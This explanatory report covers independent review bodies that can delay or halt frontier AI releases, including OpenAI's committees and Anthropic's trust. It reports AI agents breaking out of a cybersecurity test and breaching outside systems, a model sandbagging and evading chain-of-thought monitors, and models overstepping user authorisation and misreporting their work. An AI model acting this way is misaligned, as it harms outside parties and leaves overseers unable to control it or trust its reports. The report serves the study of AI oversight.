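# Independent review bodies with authority to delay or halt frontier AI releases

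## What it means for a review body to be able to stop a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The company that builds one usually decides for itself when to release it to people outside the company, whether a few business partners or the public. The managers who make that decision are also responsible for revenue and the company's competitive position. A review body is a person or group, separate from the managers who want to release, that examines whether a release is safe. For AI, these bodies include board committees at OpenAI, a trust that elects directors at Anthropic, government testing institutes and the European Union's AI Office. Medicine and nuclear power have had comparable bodies for decades. Review bodies differ greatly in what they can do about a release they think is dangerous. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke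 and colleagues, 2026) says that at most AI companies an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything".

### How a developer decides to release a model

Most of the large developers follow a written safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, which introduced the idea in 2023, lists twelve companies with one, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model without extra protection could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, for example, a model crosses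 the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological weapon. The higher "Critical" threshold marks a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker would look for ways round the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can ask for slower, deeper testing, such as having human experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, covering safeguards, which are measures added to a model to prevent misuse or misbehaviour, such as filters that block dangerous requests. The group then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.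 OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions.

Insiders also make the final decision at Anthropic and Google. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and the model can be released. They need the approval of the board and the trust only when a comparison with the risks from other companies' models plays a major role in the decision. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. According to a separate Google report (2026), a Launch Review forum inside Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases.

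A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development at the Critical level only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a new model had reached that level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later the company released the model with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported. Disputes at a launch are therefore usually about whether the safeguards are good enough, which no test settles by itself, rather than whether the model would be dangerous without them.

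### Undiscovered dangers and discounted warnings

Developers test for misalignment, among other dangers. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend, for instance by hiding its actions from the people who supervise it. This differs from misuse, in which the model follows the instructions of someone who means harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists misalignment among the causes of loss of control, which occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

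A developer can release a dangerous model because nobody found the danger, and developers acknowledge this possibility. OpenAI regards any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Its framework also covers "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to show its models will not commit sabotage, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

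A dangerous release can also follow a discounted warning, which is evidence of danger that decision-makers had but judged too weak or unimportant to act on. The safety policies leave plenty of room for this. Both OpenAI and Google combine test results with a broader judgment of the evidence, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Both companies also take rivals' models into account. Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk if a comparable model with few protections is already public. OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards when a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. These arguments can be sound, but they also give decision-makers the easiest ways to discount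 an inconvenient finding.

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next threshold. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that this gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. That incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026, and the new version dropped the commitment. Williams and Freund think this makes a release at unacceptable risk more likely, although they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They also point out that Anthropic could now publish a report finding the risk unacceptably high and release the model anyway.

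A review body mainly helps when a developer discounts warnings. Its members read the developer's evidence with no launch date to defend, and they may notice that a conclusion does not follow from the results, or that someone has explained away an awkward result. A body can help uncover dangers that the existing tests missed only if it runs or commissions its own tests, and the companies promise little of this in their policies. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to comment on the reasoning in its risk reports, which is useful, but those reviewers rely on evidence that Anthropic has gathered.

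### Kinds of power

A review body may spot a warning that a company has discounted and still be unable to act on it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which exists if somebody can monitor or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. Five kinds of power can supply that authority. A hypothetical company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its testers have found that the model sometimes switches off the log of its actions, but its managers have decided that this is a harmless quirk.

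Advisory power is the right to give an opinion that the decision-maker may reject. If a safety committee with only advisory power recommends delaying a release, the chief executive can disagree and release the model anyway.

The power to delay is the right to hold a release until stated conditions are met. For example, the committee orders the engineers to move the log to a system the model cannot reach and to repeat the tests. They finish on 20 June, and the model is released that afternoon.

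A veto is the right to forbid a release, and the developer cannot override it alone. If a regulator refuses permission, for example, the company can go to court or come back with a different model, but it cannot release the refused model on its own authority.

Appointment power is the right to choose or remove the directors who oversee the release decision, but not to take part in the decision itself. For example, a trust with only this power might learn about the log in May and be unable to delay or stop the launch. In July it could replace two directors, and the new board could then hire a more cautious chief executive.

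Recall power is the right to restrict or withdraw a model after its release. For example, a government agency could order a company to cut off access to its model after logs vanish at a hospital that uses it. Such an order works while the model runs on the company's own computers. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, no one can withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

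A body can hold several of these powers or only one, and proposals that sound alike may differ in which powers they grant. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two company proposals from 2026. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse one.

Someone with higher authority may be able to override each of these powers by deciding to proceed against the review body's view. A single executive can override an advisory opinion, but overriding a regulator's veto may take a judge, a minister or a new law.

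### Six questions to ask of any review body

It is hard to judge how much a review body's formal power matters without knowing the conditions under which its members work. Six questions help identify those conditions, and they apply to drug committees as well as AI regulators.

1. Who appoints and pays the body? A reviewer who depends on the developer for income has a reason to go easy. Anthropic bars external reviewers with a financial interest in the company; Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further and pay evaluators from a common fund, so that no laboratory pays the people who scrutinise it.
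2. What does it see? A summary, the full test results and the model itself are three very different things to review.
3. What can it stop? Besides the kind of power, this covers its reach. Some bodies have a say over public release but none over the company's use of the model inside its own walls, or over further training.
4. Who can override it, and does the override leave a public trace?
5. What happens if it stays silent? In some systems nothing moves without the body's approval. In others the release goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. Anthropic gives external reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, and its policy does not make a release wait for them.
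6. Has it ever used its power? To Rosenbacke and colleagues, a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact".

### A four-step model of a corrected warning

A corrected warning is a discounted warning that a review body took up and that then changed the decision. Some writers treat a veto as enough to produce one. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on the military use of AI research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that knowing about a risk changes little when nobody has the authority to block, and that ethics review paperwork can even replace a change in the decision. In their toy model, responsibility diminishes along a chain of *n* people or organisations, and the enforceable share is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, where α is the chance that each further link coordinates with the rest. With six links and α at 0.95, the share is about 0.13. They set the share to 1 when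 there is a binding veto. This is a generous assumption, because it supposes that the veto holder knows what is going on, cares, acts and prevails.

Those four suppositions can be written as separate chances. A review body corrects a discounted warning only if it sees the warning, takes it seriously, has the power to act and uses it, and meets no override. Each chance applies only to the cases that got through the step before, so the chance of a correction is their product:

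P(corrected) = P(sees) × P(takes seriously) × P(acts) × P(no override)

The values below are invented. Multiplied together they give 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168, or about one warning in six.

| Step | Invented chance | Chance of correction if this step alone rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The body sees the warning | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| It takes the warning seriously | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| It has the power to act and uses it | 0.5 | 0.34 |
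| Nobody overrides it | 0.8 | 0.21 |

With these numbers, the best single improvement is to give the body full power to stop a release and have it always use that power, but two in three warnings would still go uncorrected. If its decisions were also never overridden, the share of warnings corrected would rise only to 0.42, because the body would still not see some warnings and would dismiss others. Better access and judgment can help almost as much as power. Raising the first two chances to 0.9 and leaving the others unchanged gives 0.32. These figures cover only discounted warnings. If half of all dangerous releases came from dangers that nobody had found, a body with the original values and no tests of its own would prevent about one dangerous release in twelve.

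The third step gives a score of 0.5 both to a committee that has a full legal veto but is willing to use it only half the time and to one that always acts but has authority over only half the cases, although the difference matters in practice. The steps also affect one another. Members who expect an override may not bother to object, and managers who fear a veto may become careful about what they write down.

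Because the model counts only successes, a body that objects to everything scores too well. Managers are sometimes right to discount a warning. Suppose they were right to discount 90 warnings out of 100, and that a review body with the values above could not tell the good warnings from the bad. It would change about 17 decisions, and about 15 of those releases would have been safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with a supervisor, which disrupts safe work if its threshold for stepping in is too low and lets danger through if the threshold is too high.

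Even when the warning is sound, a delay also makes users wait for whatever good the model would have done. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This objection is strongest against a body that binds a single company, and much weaker against a regulator that can hold every developer in its market to the same rule, though developers abroad may still be out of reach.

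The model leaves out deterrence, which works in the other direction. If managers know that a committee will read the test results and can hold the launch, they may fix the log in April, leaving no warning to discount by June. An effective committee could therefore go years without stopping a release, but so could a timid or ill-informed one. A large number of stops is also hard to interpret, since it can reflect alert reviewers or careless developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore put less weight on the number of stops than on how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop became necessary.

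## OpenAI's board and safety committees

Three bodies have had some power to check OpenAI's managers: a safety board shared with Microsoft, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and a committee of that nonprofit board. The nonprofit's directors used their greatest power once, when they fired CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, and had to reinstate him within five days. It is harder to establish whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

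### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and gained the right to build OpenAI's models into its own products. A new model could therefore reach the public through either company, and the two set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models for serious risks before release.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, months before OpenAI announced that model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval, and that the safety board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it learned of the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, then acknowledged that it had and that the safety board had not reviewed the test. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography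 of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reports that Altman had not told the company's directors about the test, and that one of them learned of it from an employee after a long board meeting.

A second dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. By Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department did not think the model needed the safety board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not confirm this. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, included material from Murati in a long memo to the independent directors about Altman's conduct. Sutskever confirmed in a 2025 deposition that he wrote the memo and had taken much of it on trust from Murati. Altman may have misrepresented the legal department's view, or there may have been a misunderstanding.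 There was also an ordinary case for exempting GPT-4 Turbo from review, since it was an update to a model already in public use.

The safety board could review only what managers brought to it, and in practice the managers decided which models needed review. In both episodes, the board did not see the case in time, so it failed at the first step of the four-step model of a corrected warning. The extent of the board's power did not decide the outcome of either episode.

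### The removal of Sam Altman and its reversal

The nonprofit's directors had the much larger power to dismiss the chief executive, because they controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. This was close to the power to appoint one.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. Altman returned within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his board seat.

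The directors had the right to dismiss the chief executive, and no court, regulator or shareholder overruled them. But they could not make the staff stay, and an AI company without its researchers is worth little, even to a nonprofit that wants to keep AI safe. Microsoft had offered the staff jobs and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion and that the crisis put in doubt. The directors made matters worse by not explaining their reasons, which left sympathetic employees unable to defend the decision.

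People who were involved still disagree about whether the dismissal had much to do with safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury decided against Musk in May 2026, Gioino reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

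These accounts conflict less than they appear to. A board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety reviews has a safety problem, even if no product has alarmed it. But the directors were not acting on a test result or trying to stop a particular model. The crisis is therefore good evidence about whether a board can keep a formal power when staff and investors resist, but weak evidence about how well it would judge a dangerous release.

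### The Safety and Security Committee

The new board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members were Bret Taylor, the board's chair, who also led the committee; D'Angelo; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees joined them, including the heads of alignment, security and preparedness. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so Altman helped advise a board he sat on about the safety of work he managed.

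The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards. As a result, in September 2024 OpenAI turned it into what the company called an independent oversight committee. Altman, Taylor and the employee members left, while D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman remained. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also gave the committee a role in launches for the first time.

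People have since described that role in terms that do not match.

| Date | Who described it | Wording | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | "making recommendations to the full Board" | Advisory |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | "authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed" | Power to delay |
| November 2025 | Kolter | "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" | Advisory, if someone can refuse the request |
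| June 2026 | Gioino | "veto rights over safety-related decisions" | Veto |

The September 2024 announcement is also ambiguous about who can delay a release. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which could mean that either body can act alone or that they must act together. If the committee needs the board's agreement, its independence matters much less.

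In October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that allowed it to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The attorneys general, who supervise charities in their states, had to be satisfied that the nonprofit's mission would survive. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations in decisions about them. The agreements let the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This gives the committee at least the power to delay a release, and amounts to a veto if OpenAI can never meet the conditions.

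Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements also gave the committee outside backing. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could have weakened the committee by a vote. To do so now, the company would have to deal with two state officials who made the committee a condition of the restructuring.

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all the directors of the company. The two boards differ little, which limits the committee's independence. Taylor chairs both, and in late 2025 three of the committee's four members also sat on the company's board, leaving Kolter as the only one without a vote there. California's agreement gives him "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to the information the board receives about AI safety decisions. Because of the overlap,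 most of the people who can delay a launch hear about the company's plans early, but they also share responsibility for the business that a delay would hurt.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee, its second member from outside the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded a research organisation in the same field, and has tested frontier models for the US government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his role as a government adviser, he will withdraw from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment gives the committee a second specialist in machine learning, which should help members decide whether a strange test result is serious.

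The committee gets most of its information from the people it oversees. Company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it receives reports on models after launch and has regular contact with the safety teams. It first reviewed o1, which OpenAI launched in September 2024, examining the launch criteria and the test results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without staff, its members have to look for weaknesses in a safety case using material that someone else has selected.

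Silence from the committee appears to let a release go ahead, because it oversees the leadership's decisions without having to sign each one.

When O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or demand changes to one, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. There are decent reasons for confidentiality, since it lets members speak more freely and safety evaluations may contain information that would help an attacker. But OpenAI could publish the number of releases the committee has delayed without revealing its discussions or the contents of the evaluations. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether managers take the committee seriously or whether it approves whatever it receives.

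### Agent incidents and training pauses in 2026

The clearest example of a discounted warning at OpenAI came from its own test systems. In July 2026, a group of its agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, went beyond a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, required the agents to write attacks on software.

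Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, well before the breach, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents on the internet without permission. The agents had built the message board using Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages. They later got online by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory that its makers did not know about. About a month after the team's observations, on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation but decided they did not need to.

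In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but said this was clear only with hindsight. That is partly fair, because an engineer who sees only that an agent has left notes in a storage tool may think it merely odd. Unauthorised internet access is harder to excuse, because the separation between the test and the outside world was itself a safety measure, and the agents had already got through it.

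Another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. She notes that the events closely resembled the lead-up to the Hugging Face breach. This makes the on-call decision look less like bad luck on one shift, because people at the company had already seen agents organise themselves and interfere with an outside site, yet the company had not adopted a rule that would have stopped the next test.

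The Safety and Security Committee was poorly placed to correct such a mistake. It can delay a release, but this was an internal test of models that might never be released in that form. The committee meets for briefings, so it cannot make a decision that falls to whoever is on call. It could have helped earlier by insisting that certain events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, automatically stop a test and be reported to senior people. This is within its remit because the Foundation gives it oversight of safety and security practices throughout OpenAI.

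After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. The company said in September that it used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. It waited longer to resume certain large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. One resumed on 28 August, after OpenAI set new security requirements, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff may use it internally, which closes part of the gap in a system built around public release.

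The company delayed GPT-6 Astra during the same period and released it on 3 September. Its managers had encouraging evidence from two tests. They built the first from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, adding decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the decoys in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In the second, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

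They also had unfavourable evidence. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI disclosed at the launch that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. This weakens the favourable results, because a model that can underperform undetected can look safer in tests than it is, although a decision-maker could reasonably reply that Astra did so only on instruction. The UK's AI Security Institute later found that Astra attacked software projects without permission in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Review bodies exist to make this kind of judgement, with good evidence on both sides and a launch waiting, but OpenAI's safety summary does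 not name the people who made it.

By late September the company had gone further and suspended tool-use training for its most capable models, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Besides the Hugging Face breach, she mentions an agent that in June gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

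### The GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 decisions

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was meant to run ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex and to handle harder tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within what the user had authorised and on accurately telling the user what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions. The two faults are worse together, because nobody is in a position to correct an agent's overstepping if it misreports what it did.

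The decision hurt OpenAI. The news came out the day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Some people suspected a publicity stunt meant to make the model sound powerful. Jackson doubted this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

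He credited OpenAI for what he called a "seemingly unilateral" decision, but he objected to a private company making it at all. A company that behaves well one month may not the next, and rivals may use the pause to catch up. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. His argument does not depend on OpenAI having misjudged GPT-6.1. The company's testers found a problem, and its managers believed them and stopped the launch, so a review body would have had no ignored warning to act on. The case shows that managers can stop a release under commercial pressure, but it does not show that they would if the evidence were weaker or a rival were closer.

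OpenAI planned to train later versions from the same underlying model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after dropping its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well on most alignment evaluations as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on the market, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) devotes a section to this fault, headed "Blocker Deception".

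This resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. The newer model may well have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, in which case the release was consistent with the earlier rejection. Jain's September statement didn't include a figure for the bar that GPT-6.1 had missed, so it can't be used to check this. Managers may have applied the same standard to both models, or a looser one to the newer model after the company had already lost a launch. An independent committee with both sets of results could quickly determine which.

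Mowshowitz was not reassured by the similar scores. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting past the monitors that read its reasoning. He argues that if models become better at recognising tests, equal scores mean safety is getting worse. The inference is plausible, but it depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which cannot be determined from a score alone.

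OpenAI did act on at least one outside warning before the launch. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test using requests for help in evading screening. An early variant of the model rarely refused these requests when OpenAI's separate filters were switched off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later, and the updated model refused every request in the test. The flaw had removed a second line of defence, but the danger to the public was limited because every variant with the full safeguards had refused throughout. Advisory power was enough to get the flaw fixed in this case, where the repair was quick and did not threaten the launch.

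Public accounts only partly show who made these decisions. On-call staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue. OpenAI announced the training pauses, the delay and release of GPT-6 Astra, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 as company decisions, and Jain explained the cancellation. Neither OpenAI's September statements on GPT-6 Astra nor Stanciuc's and Jackson's articles on GPT-6.1 mention the Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation's announcement of Christiano's appointment that month describes the committee's role but no decision about a release. The committee should have received a briefing on each major launch, and its members may have pressed privately for any of these delays, but none of these accounts shows it changing a decision.

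David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The pauses and the cancelled launch support that reply. Robinson's complaint still matters because the committee depends on OpenAI's staff for nearly everything it knows, and it may never hear of a problem if employees think raising it is pointless.

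### Do such guardians make things worse?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thinks OpenAI's arrangement was a mistake from the start. He and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, studied "mission guardians", their term for people a company empowers to put a social purpose ahead of its investors. Gioino sets out their argument, which starts with an example involving ice cream.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli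 licensee permanent rights. It later separated from its ice cream business.

Fried sees the same sequence at OpenAI. The directors dismissed Altman because they did not trust him to run a safe company. The attempt put investors at risk, Altman returned, and the directors who had worried about safety left, as did leading researchers who shared their concerns. By the directors' own standards, he argues, the company became less safe. He does not think the 2025 restructuring fixed the problem, because the guardians are hardly more constrained than before. He expects the present directors, whom he describes as Altman's choice, to do nothing drastic. But he thinks such an arrangement has to work for decades, including under successors who may be less agreeable. He would rather give investors a way to remove guardians who go too far, because guardians who know they can be removed will moderate their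 demands.

His account of the incentives is persuasive. If guardians can impose large losses on investors, and investors cannot dismiss them, investors have a strong reason to bypass them. It is much less clear that the guardians caused the damage he attributes to them.

The Unilever figures are a poor measure because part of the fall in its shares had nothing to do with Ben & Jerry's. That part came in January 2022, when investors reacted badly to Unilever's attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. OpenAI's directors did expose investors to a serious risk, but those investors did well. The share sale around the time of the crisis valued the company at about $86 billion, and by October 2025 its valuation had reached $500 billion.

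Fried's claim that the directors left safety worse off needs a comparison with what would have happened without them. If OpenAI had never had a nonprofit board, Altman would still have run the company, and researchers who disagreed with him might still have left. Fried can fairly say that the directors used up their influence and achieved nothing. To show that they made safety worse, he would need evidence that their presence had been restraining managers before November 2023, and that evidence would support having guardians. One director who voted to dismiss Altman, D'Angelo, also kept his seat and later served on the Safety and Security Committee.

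The lesson also depends on which power failed. Dismissing a chief executive threatens everyone's job and shares, which gives the whole company a reason to resist. Holding one model for three weeks while engineers fix a fault threatens very little. OpenAI's staff did not revolt when the company dropped GPT-6.1 entirely, although it helped that management made the decision. A committee could delay launches many times without provoking a crisis, while the old board could use its power of dismissal only once. Fried's evidence counts much more against the power to dismiss a chief executive than against the power to delay a launch.

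Fried and his critics can agree that the sample is weak, since only three companies have given guardians this kind of power over investors, and one of them, Anthropic, has not yet faced a comparable test. Fried also would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreements should its structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The committee's power would then depend on how firmly those two elected officials held to the terms.

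### Google DeepMind and Amazon

OpenAI's arrangements look weak compared with a regulator's, but some of its largest competitors have less independent review. Google DeepMind relies on its internal Launch Review forum. Amazon has promised not to deploy a model that crosses one of its critical thresholds without adequate safeguards, but its senior executives judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Amazon and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, both have boards with independent directors, who could in principle intervene in a launch as in any other business decision. But management decides at both companies, and a manager who discounts a warning does not have to persuade a separate safety committee that the release can go ahead.

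## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main outside check, and it operates one level above a safety committee. It chooses most of the company's directors, who oversee the managers who release models. The trustees do not normally have a say in a release, with one narrow exception.

When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it described it as a remedy for a gap in company law. Stockholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, which gives directors strong reasons to look after them, but people whom a dangerous model might harm have none of these powers. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh the public interest against profit, but nobody outside the stockholders could make them do so. The company wanted the trust to act as "a different kind of stockholder" that would hold directors accountable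 for considering the public interest.

### How the trust works

Anthropic created a special class of stock, called Class T, and issued it to the trust. The stock carries the right to elect and remove certain directors, but no meaningful share of the profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the design as the company's outside lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under that design, the trust would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust now has the right to fill four.

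The Long-Term Benefit Trust is legally a Delaware purpose trust. Its trustees pursue a stated aim, unlike those of an ordinary trust, who manage property for particular people, such as a child who will inherit it. The aim, which matches Anthropic's own, is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The trust has places for five trustees, who must have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic's board picked the first five: Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's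 Safety and Security Committee.

Only Shah remains. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had left that seat in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A rule against owning shares does little to protect trustees' independence if they can move straight into the management they oversee, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as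 a trustee.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this view. Since Christiano's departure, no trustee has come from technical alignment work, although Anthropic describes AI safety as one of the trust's fields of expertise. An experimental physicist can tell whether a conclusion follows from the data, but may find it harder to judge whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is a quirk or an early sign of something worse. Discounted warnings about AI often depend on that judgement.

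### The directors the trust has chosen

| Director | Background | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Co-founder and chief executive of Confluent, a data software company | May 2024 to May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since May 2025 |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official under Donald Trump | Since February 2026 |
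| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 |

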